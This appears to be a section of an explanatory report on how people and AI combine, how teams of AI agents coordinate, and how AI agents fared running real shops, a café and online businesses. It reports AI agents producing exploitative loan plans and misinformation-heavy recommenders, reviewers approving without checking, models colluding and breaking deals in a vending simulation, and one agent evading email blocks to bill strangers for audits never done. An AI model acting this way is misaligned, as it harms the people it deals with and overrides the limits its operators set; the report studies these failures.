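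A person who improves one AI's results can worsen those of a more accurate AI. For example, a reviewer of yes-or-no answers might correct 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly reverse 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, then in 1,000 cases the reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 errors and reverses 45 of the 900 correct answers, for a net gain of 15 correct answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer corrects 6 of the 10 errors and reverses about 50 of the 990 correct answers, for a net loss of about 44. The reviewer lowers the result once the AI's accuracy exceeds roughly 92%. A sensible reviewer would reverse fewer answers as the AI improved, but only after noticing the improvement.

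Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Vaccaro and colleagues say it may be worth keeping people involved in radiology and bail decisions, where a rare error can be extremely harmful, even if they lower average accuracy. With the 99% AI, the reviewer would still be worthwhile, leaving wages aside, if each corrected error prevented more than about eight times the harm caused by a spoiled answer.

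### Choosing when to override

People often fail to follow the AI when they should. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses ten datasets in which people made their own judgment and then saw the AI's. The AI disagreed with them and was right in 21% of all cases. They switched to its answer in only 34% of those, so they rejected correct advice in about 14% of all cases. The paper also tests an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When the AI was right, this arrangement produced the correct answer about 10 percentage points more often than giving people the AI's advice did. Because this result compares two ways of combining people and AI, the better one could still do worse than the AI alone.

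People can also follow the AI when they shouldn't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a system that sent people the cases on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on only 46 of 122 such cases (a = 0.38), so people didn't have to be very accurate to help. But one form of AI assistance raised their accuracy by 17 points on the cases the AI had got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5 points on those it had got wrong, which were the ones where people mainly needed help. A different method, which had people answer smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers, didn't show this imbalance, but it left them 25 points less accurate than the first method did on the cases the AI had got right.

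Letting a fixed rule choose between human and AI ratings seems more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the majority vote of human raters was significantly less accurate than the AI's ratings. Combining the two this way still gave significantly more accurate ratings than the AI alone, because the rule used the human ratings selectively. Giving people AI help on the cases left to them made little difference, at least when the assistant avoided steering them toward an answer. They were right 67% of the time without help, 69% with a search tool and 65% when the assistant presented a debate.

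People can sometimes choose well without a rule. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on question-answering teams in which a person guessed first, then saw two AI answers and could switch. People alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. The teams got 81.7% right. Picking the team's best AI for each question would have scored only about three-quarters, so people must have contributed some correct answers that none of the AI systems gave. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers.

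These people were far weaker than the AI and still produced synergy, contrary to the usual pattern. Their job was much like that of the freestyle chess players who chose between engines. They had an advantage over someone reviewing a single AI, because when two AI systems disagree, a person can tell without further checking that one of them is wrong. As in chess, software may eventually take over that job.

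### Experiments inside companies

Experiments inside companies are more realistic than those in which strangers judge hotel reviews. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a one-day experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, and the best proposals went to the heads of those units. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4.

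Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing which condition each came from. Compared with one person without AI, a pair without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better, one person with AI 0.37 better, and a pair with AI 0.39 better. Once people had AI, adding a second professional made almost no difference on average. The second person may have mattered more for exceptional ideas. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal ranked in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A second person might therefore be worth the salary to a company that launches only its best few ideas.

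None of the four arms was the AI alone, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.37 GPT-4 would have achieved if given the business problem by itself, and how much depended on a person working with it. Many participants submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI, while others used none of its sentences and perhaps consulted it only for ideas. An AI-only arm would have taken little extra work, since the researchers had already written recommended prompts and arranged for the judges.

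Participants in the experiment produced five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for pairs with AI and 20% for a random choice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that human judgment remains valuable in selecting ideas. That may be right, but the participants with AI might not have used it to choose, and no one tested how well the AI would have chosen by itself. The AI groups still developed better ideas, because they had better ones to choose from.

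*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prescribed way of working would help employees at the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All 388 employees had Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, so there was no arm without AI. There was no AI-only arm either. The employees worked in pairs and had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half the pairs worked as they liked. The others had to meet by video, talk the plan through and have Copilot draft it from the transcript.

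The pairs assigned the prescribed method produced fewer and worse documents. Of the 165 participants whose behaviour the researchers could classify, only 37 worked as intended, while 77 couldn't meet their partner online and 51 met but didn't use Copilot together. The prescribed sessions were also all in the afternoon and the others all in the morning, so the time of day may have affected the results. In a second task, which employees did individually, training them to treat the AI as a "thought partner" was associated with higher quality among the best documents. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the prescribed method, but better evidence that a plausible process can fail because of ordinary problems such as getting two people into the same call.

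The evidence can also be old. The Procter & Gamble experiment took place in mid-2024 and was published in a journal in 2026. Because the 2026 meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of its results probably come from models that companies have since replaced. Newer models would do better alone, so if people kept overriding them as before, they would now lower the result by more.

### Average teams and well-run ones

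Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, people came for one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. They had little chance to learn when to trust the AI, and less than almost any employee who works with the same system for a month would have.

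Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers. The estimated synergy was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with synergy at about 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may just make the AI more persuasive until people have seen how often it is wrong. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments might explain the gap. The 0.30 estimate also comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero.

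Practice may help in a more limited way than these figures suggest. In three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow participants from case to case, people came to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Learning to defer in this way removes the losses from bad overrides and brings the team's accuracy up to A. To go beyond A, people must also learn where the AI fails, which takes longer when the AI fails rarely.

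A well-run organisation, in the sense used here, would give the hotel-review task to the AI alone and the bird task to people and AI together, because it wouldn't knowingly keep an arrangement that does worse than one of its parts. The average loss of 0.35 therefore mostly describes arrangements that such an organisation would drop once it had compared them with people alone and with AI alone. A manager who only compares employees with and without AI will see the gain of 0.53, conclude that the combination works, and not discover that the AI would have done better alone.

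The experiments also usually score accuracy or quality and ignore wages, which favours the combination of person and AI. If the two together are one point more accurate than the AI alone, the meta-analyses count that as synergy, even if the firm could have gained two points by spending the person's pay on more computing.

The choice of tasks favours the AI. To compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, Vaccaro and colleagues had to exclude work that people or AI can't do without the other. They also note that researchers may have studied unusual tasks and ways of working. In the included tasks, someone has already decided what the question is and how to score the answer. Most of the work of running the pump-manual firm for a year doesn't come prepared like this. If an AI can't yet do that work unaided, an experiment that compares all three can't include it, because there would be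 no AI-only result.

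## Teams made only of AI agents: what coordination adds and what it loses

The experiments on human-AI pairs mostly gave the AI one question at a time. An AI-only firm would probably divide its work among many agents, if only because one agent can't answer every customer and produce eleven translations at once. Like a firm of people, it would then have to split up the goal, match tasks to agents and keep them all informed. Even if each agent were better than the employee it replaced, the firm could be worse if the agents coordinated badly, so Y(A) depends on how well they coordinate as well as on the model.

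### A consultancy and a software team without people

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built two small firms out of AI agents and gave every task both to a team of agents and to a single agent running the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the others work at two partner programmes.

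In the consultancy, managers oversee the work, specialists analyse one area such as costs, and interns do narrow jobs such as searching the web. In each round, agents can email the colleagues on their contact lists, and a communication director writes the final proposal for the client. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and is told to simulate the firm's deliberations before it writes. In the software team, a project manager splits the client's requirements into tickets for coding agents, who work on shared code. Before finishing a ticket, a coder asks another coder for approval. Coders have no other direct contact with each other.

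In all 12 tasks, a business goal conflicts with an ethical one. The ten consultancy scenarios come from enforcement actions by US federal agencies. In one, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans, and its most profitable customers are poorer households that keep refinancing their debts. One of the two software tasks is to choose 50 news articles to recommend, with the aim of getting as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories tend to get more views. The other is to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

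The researchers scored the software by running it on data that the agents hadn't seen. For the consultancy, seven AI models from different companies graded each proposal from 1 to 7. They used one rubric from consulting competitions and another adapted from the constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The "ethics score" therefore measures how closely a proposal follows one developer's specification of good behaviour.

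With Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent, on average. In the consultancy, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on the seven-point scale. Part of this gap came from refusals, which earned nearly full marks for ethics and were more common among single agents, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. On the loan task, where Shen and colleagues report scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent got 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the team got 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested programmes to improve customers' finances. The team proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend this to regulators.

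To check the AI graders, the researchers asked crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. They asked the crowdworkers to ignore tone and judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave the single agent 0.72 and the team 0.38, while the AI graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was smaller in the crowdworkers' ratings, but still large. Only one person rated each proposal, so we don't know how much people would have agreed with one another.

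Much of the gain in business scores seems to come from how the rubric treats ethical objections. It marks down a proposal that turns to a "more generic or ethical problem" than the client's, so a single agent that rejects the bank's plan loses business points for the same decision that earns it ethics points. Results from a newer model, Opus 4.5, support this explanation. In the consultancy, the team's ethics deficit shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, and its business advantage shrank from 0.55 to 0.06. The business advantage shrank because the team's score fell, without any rise in the single agent's score. If exchanging emails had produced much better business ideas, more of the advantage should have remained.

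Both gaps also nearly closed in the sepsis task. In the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a team, but the gap between the two arrangements remained. Among other models, Claude Sonnet 4 showed similarly large gaps in the consultancy. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini achieved better business results alone than in a team because its agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

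### How a team loses a constraint

Some requirements apply to a whole product rather than to any one part of it. In the pump-manual firm, a customer might insist that the manual use one name for each pump part. If one agent writes "seal" throughout chapter 2 and another writes "gasket" for the same part throughout chapter 5, the manual breaks the rule even though each chapter is consistent. To prevent this, whoever splits the work has to include the rule in every assignment, or someone has to check the finished manual against the rule.

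The software team failed at both. The news task allowed at most 5% of recommended articles to be misinformation. In one run, one agent wrote documentation stating that the system would minimise the spread of misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. The system's recommendations were 88% misinformation and got 4.1 million views. A single agent that considered both aims when designing its formula also exceeded the limit, but by much less, with 20% misinformation and 2.7 million views.

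Peer approval was supposed to catch such errors, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and look no further. Shen and colleagues describe a coding agent that had received no instructions about misinformation and devised a strategy that maximised it. The reviewer approved the strategy without mentioning that it conflicted with the more balanced algorithm the reviewer had written for its own part of the system.

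In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did their tasks without objecting. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and continued the work. A refusal within a team may therefore only remove the agent that objected, rather than end the work as it would if that agent were working alone. Agents that stayed involved often added warnings to a harmful plan instead of blocking it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' training to be helpful, which led them to accommodate other agents as they would users.

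Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and hub-and-spoke teams, and found that structure had only small effects. The ethics score depended mainly on how many agents had prompts telling them to ignore ethics. In their data, the most effective remedy was a newer model. They also report that simple fixes based on review didn't close the gap, and they leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide rules to future work.

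The study is poor evidence that people would have done better, because none of its teams included people. It shows only that a team of Claude agents can behave worse than one Claude agent. Every consultancy scenario comes from conduct that a regulator had alleged against real people and companies, including Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Human firms also leave awkward colleagues out of emails and lose sight of constraints when they divide up work.

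### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the performance of a single agent with that of four kinds of team, using up to four agents. The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In a centralised team, they report to a lead agent, while in a decentralised team they discuss the work with one another. A hybrid team has a lead agent and some discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same total number of reasoning steps.

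| Task | Single agent's average score | Best team, relative to single agent | Worst team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing reported software faults | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning how to craft items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

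The average effect across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but the results varied too much for that average to be informative. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news about a merger while others studied the company's filings and the effects on its operations. The lead agent then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Only the crafting agent was needed, and the messages between agents used up steps that could have gone into planning.

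Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain and coordination still takes effort. Their results fit this only loosely. On each of the three sets of tasks where the single agent scored below 45%, at least one kind of team beat it, but the gain on command-line work was only 2%. Teams also did slightly better on office tasks, where the single agent scored above 45%. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems to matter more. Financial analysis and Minecraft planning scored almost the same on the researchers' measure of complexity, but teams helped on one and hurt on the other.

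Teams also used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as the single agent. Measured by tasks failed, their error rate rose by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The study also reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause.

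The number of tokens agents use to communicate can grow quickly once a team has more than four agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use rose with the square of the number of agents, so doubling a team roughly quadruples the tokens it uses. Performance often rose at first and then fell as teams grew. On questions of logic and abstract algebra, going from one agent to eight reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, by 27%, because the agents confused one another with redundant or conflicting arguments. On factual questions, the extra agents sometimes contributed knowledge that made up for part of an initial decline. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which the gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew.

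An AI-only firm can use a single agent wherever a team does worse. It can give the financial analysis to four agents and the Minecraft planning to one. Kim and colleagues' statistical model picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases that weren't used to fit it, so the choice may be fairly easy to automate for familiar kinds of task. A firm of people has less freedom, because one employee can't do forty people's work, even if the result would be more coherent. Bad coordination therefore reduces Y(A) only for work that is too large or too urgent for a single agent, or that agents divide when they shouldn't.

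### Why teams fail on shared work

Much of a software company's work is of this kind, because several programmers change the same code at once. *CooperBench* (2026) had two agents build one feature each, and the features could conflict. For example, one agent changed how a program saves images while the other added backups to the same process. Although the two agents could talk to each other, those running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25% of cases, about half the rate of one agent that built both features.

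*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) helps explain why. A single agent that knew both requirements did far better than two agents that each knew only their own and worked in parallel. Giving agents the correct tests didn't close the gap, although with those tests the single agent passed 98% of the cases with contradictory requirements. Letting the agents take repeated turns cost almost twice as much as using the single agent and produced no more joint successes than one handover from the first agent to the second. Taking turns also wouldn't work in a company where hundreds of programmers each run their own agents.

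Part of this deficit arises because agents were not given information that a competent manager would have passed on. It shows more about how much agents lose without a good brief than about what they could do with one. But in an AI-only firm an agent has to write the brief, and the project manager in Shen and colleagues' study was an agent that sometimes left out the constraint that mattered.

Cemri and colleagues made the most widely used catalogue of such failures in 2025. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 records of agent teams working in seven software frameworks and lists 14 kinds of failure. These failures fall into three groups: poor specification of tasks and roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. All three occurred in the news task, where the tickets omitted a constraint, two agents worked at cross purposes, and the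 reviewer approved the result.

Checking is difficult partly because a failed run can look like a successful one. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that agent teams often finish without any error signal, and that AI judges can disagree about what went wrong. Discussion among agents doesn't always help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes case studies in which agents estimated probabilities together. In one, criticism from the others made agents abandon a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence, and the team ended up confident in a wrong impression.

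*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that teams of AI agents often fail in the same ways as human teams but may do so more frequently, though it does not measure the difference.

Whether better models will solve the problem is in dispute. Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), expected that better models would be "insufficient" and that teams would also need good organisational design. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Cemri and colleagues had already found in an early version of their research that clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough by themselves. The Opus 4.5 results give some hope, because most of the same consultancy's ethics gap disappeared when only the model changed. The persistent gap in the news task is a reason for caution. There, the agents' intentions mattered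 less than whether the ticket mentioned the constraint. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which companies have since replaced.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

A much larger project went well when Jarred Sumner used AI agents in 2026 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun, which he began in 2021, is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works for Anthropic, and that he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite. He therefore has a conflict of interest, and few other engineers could have used that model at the time.

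The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes Sumner's method. He split the work into four parts, each with a separate copy of the code and 16 Claude agents, making 64 in all. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in about two days, or some 8,400 lines per agent. Every change had to pass two reviews by agents looking for faults before it went into the code. After the two days, none of the new code compiled, so it couldn't yet run as a program. Claude then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

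The main effort took 11 days. The Rust version has been running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, since June 2026. Sumner says it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. The programmer Simon Willison checked his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number higher than that of the latest public release, which supports the claim that the new version was in use (Willison, 2026). Neither account shows how many new faults the port introduced or how easy the code will be to maintain.

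The 64 agents may have succeeded where two agents often fail on a shared codebase partly because the model was newer, but the job also suited a team unusually well. The old program specified what each piece had to do and how the pieces fitted together, so an agent could translate one file without negotiating with agents working on other files. If every pair of agents had needed to talk, there would have been 2,016 conversations. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks that worked in either language. These checks applied to the whole program, so they could catch errors in how different agents' work fitted together. Most projects, including a new pump manual, have neither an exact original nor such tests.

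Sumner worked mostly on the process. He chose the project, though at first he didn't expect it to work. He banned slow commands that were holding the agents up, and when progress was still too slow, he divided the job into the four parts. For most of the 11 days, according to the account Willison quotes, he watched the agents' workflows, read their output for faults, and told Claude to change the procedure when something went wrong. After a few days, when many of the tests were passing, he decided the new version should replace the old one.

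The port therefore came from a human-AI organisation with one person in it. It is a better example of how few people a project may need than of an AI-only team. Nobody knows what the agents would have produced without Sumner. They might have noticed the slow commands themselves or spent days waiting for them.

### Abilities that agent teams still have to prove

Agents can carry out a division of labour when the parts are clear. They can work in parallel, combine separate findings into one report, and fix a product using tests that cover all of it. They can also coordinate without being told to. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social scientists and others, refers to swarms of agents that have coordinated in ways nobody anticipated. But a firm needs its agents to coordinate towards its own goal, and unplanned coordination may serve a different one.

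It is less certain that agents can decide how to divide work when nobody has laid out the parts, or recognise when they shouldn't divide it. There is also only weak evidence that they tell a colleague what it needs to know without being asked, or stop a project when one of them has a good objection. It is unproven that they can redesign the process after it stalls, because Sumner did that himself. None of these tests required a team to keep track of its customers, records and priorities for a year, as a real business would have to.

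These studies usually compared a team of agents with a single agent, and none compared one with a well-run organisation of people and agents. Even an 81% gain over a single agent in financial analysis therefore doesn't show that the team would beat a financial analyst using the same model.

In the news task, a person might have helped most at the end. Someone who spent ten minutes reading the 50 recommended articles would probably have noticed that 44 were false. But another agent might have noticed too if it had been given the original requirements and told to read the finished list. If so, the person's advantage would last only until the team added that step.

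## Businesses handed to AI agents

None of the agent teams in those experiments had to win a customer or pay a bill. Since 2025, a few companies have given AI agents real money and told them to run a business. Running a business involves much of what single tasks leave out, such as deciding what to sell, remembering promises made a month earlier and not running out of money.

Three companies ran the trials. Anthropic provided the premises and the model for the first one. Its partner, Andon Labs, is a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses and later opened its own shop and café. Bottleneck Labs gave agents a computer, a bank account and a deadline. The table lists the trials roughly in order of how much the organisers let the agents decide.

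| Trial | AI model | What the AI decided | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop (Project Vend), 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, later 4.0 and 4.5 | Stock, prices, replies to customers | Restocking, approving purchases, sorting out trouble |
| Andon Market, San Francisco, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Also the brand, opening hours, hiring and shifts | Signing the lease, employing the staff, approving large purchases, serving in the shop |
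| Andon Café, Stockholm, from April 2026 | Google's Gemini | Nearly everything except the coffee | Making and serving the coffee |
| A phone app for 24 hours, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | How to make an existing business grow | Supplying the app and the accounts |
| Seven businesses for 72 hours, 2026 | Seven models | Which business to start | Supplying the accounts, halting harmful runs |

### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

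The first business was a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of it under the name Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, who talked to Claudius over Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shop and played the wholesaler. The full history was too long for the model to take in at once, so Claudius kept notes on the shop's balance and expected cash flow.

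The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest drop in the shop's value. Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius for such a business, but blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and loose instructions.

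Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius got customer records, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Two more agents joined it, Seymour Cash as chief executive and Clothius as designer of T-shirts and other merchandise. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in the New York and London offices.

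Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions changed too. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the quotes became realistic. Customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts, which would have helped the business whether a person or an AI ran it.

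The chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so it was a poor check on Claudius's judgment. Clothius was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate job.

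Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try to break the system. According to Futurism, the newsroom's AI shopkeeper and AI chief executive started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

### What a simulated year adds

A simulation can isolate the model's contribution better than the lunchroom could, because different models can run the same business. In Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs built and Epoch AI describes, an agent manages a vending machine's stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final account balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on this test.

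Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $206 a day for most of the year, or roughly $63,000. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a variant where three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Competition presumably lowers what any machine can earn, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the models could have earned much more.

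Higher scores don't necessarily mean better management. In the competitive variant, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, points to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). A real firm that breaks its promises may lose its partners or end up in court, but a simulated firm can finish the year before such consequences do it much harm.

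### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Market is a physical shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. They told it to make a profit. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, picked the books, candles and games, set prices and hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna monitors the shop through security cameras.

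Andon Labs formally employs the two workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay, and Moneywise notes that its staff still approve significant purchases. Petersson's claim of zero human "decision-makers", reported by Fortune (2026), is therefore slightly overstated. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly alone, and asks "the Board" when its tools break or it is unsure about strategy. Nobody outside Andon Labs appears to have checked this account.

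After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for running the model, according to etailment. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, nearly twice the shop's total sales, so no manager could have made a profit at that level of sales.

Luna caused some of the weak sales. It asked $48 for Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, a book that normally sells for $25. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that Luna kept ordering candles and struggled with the staff schedule. By September, a visiting reporter found no customers and nothing useful to buy, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). But people chose the location and accepted the rent, and a skilled shopkeeper might have lost money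 there too.

Mona, the agent managing the Stockholm café, had much less money. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that it started in mid-April with a little over $21,000 and had less than $5,000 left by May, after sales of about $5,700. Much of the money went on setting up the café, so the early balance is weak evidence of how well Mona managed it.

The café did worse in autumn. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. If the $5,700 came from about three weeks of trading, the café took in around $270 a day at first, and ten purchases would have to average $27 each to match that. Many of the first customers probably came to see an AI-run café and didn't come back. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A busy café could cover that cost, so the lack of customers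 seems to be the more basic problem.

Mona's purchases also suggest that it did not understand its own kitchen well. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would likely explode. It then tried to deal with spoiling tomatoes by ordering 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS) reports that it also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. Any of the baristas could have stopped these orders in a few seconds if Mona had asked first.

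### Twenty-four hours, then seventy-two

Bottleneck Labs' agents had no shop floor or employees to manage, so they came closest to running a business without people. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. Saul had $350, full access to a Mac, and instructions to grow the business as much as possible within 24 hours.

Saul began sensibly. It reviewed the app's cash, users and subscriptions, and found parts of the code to improve, but decided that finding customers mattered more. It then spent most of the day failing to reach any. Bot detection kept it off Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from placing advertisements with Apple and Meta. It came closest to a normal success with the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, who gave permission to promote the app on the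 group's forum. When a bot check blocked Saul there too, the founder agreed to post the message himself.

As the deadline approached, Saul paid $99.50 for 50 people to test the app, with an incentive to buy it. Saul also sent existing users many emails, and in the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, ending at zero. The trial finished with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50 in cash. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, which presumably includes costs outside the cash balance, such as running the model.

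The organisers caused some of the failure. The bank's card-issuing system was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested this well enough. Other obstacles exist because website owners want to keep automated programs out. A person working with Saul could have passed the websites' checks and posted in a few minutes, which would have been valuable even if Saul was better at everything else.

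Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment with seven models. Each had $300, a Mac, an email address, a payment account and up to 72 hours to make as much money as possible from a business it chose. Together they sent 2,797 emails and bought ads that were displayed 76 times. They attracted 11 genuine visitors and no customers, and their only income was $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 paid itself.

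The agents spent about $360 on real purchases and about $2,800 on running the models, or $400 per agent. Each agent had only $300 to invest, so even doubling that money would have earned less than its model cost to run.

The agent running on Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did the most harm. It offered to audit people's published code and sent them free reports to attract business. When its email services blocked it for sending too many messages, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails them to recipients automatically. It billed strangers $12,350 for 50 audits that they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done, at $49 to $599 each. The Grok agent sent another $81 in unsolicited invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices.

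Most of the seven businesses failed before anyone could judge their services. Even if one in fifty visitors to a website buys something, a site with 11 visitors will make no sales about 80% of the time. The trial is therefore decent evidence that these agents were bad at attracting people, but it provides almost none about whether their services were worth buying.

### The abilities that were missing

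Whether the agents found customers decided the results of all the 2026 trials. Finding customers requires choosing a product that people want, pricing it reasonably and reaching buyers who have no reason to trust a new seller. The agents could write thousands of emails, but so can spammers, so an email from a stranger is worth very little. A human founder often starts with former colleagues, neighbours or a reputation in the trade. An AI agent could also build a reputation, but is unlikely to do so in three days.

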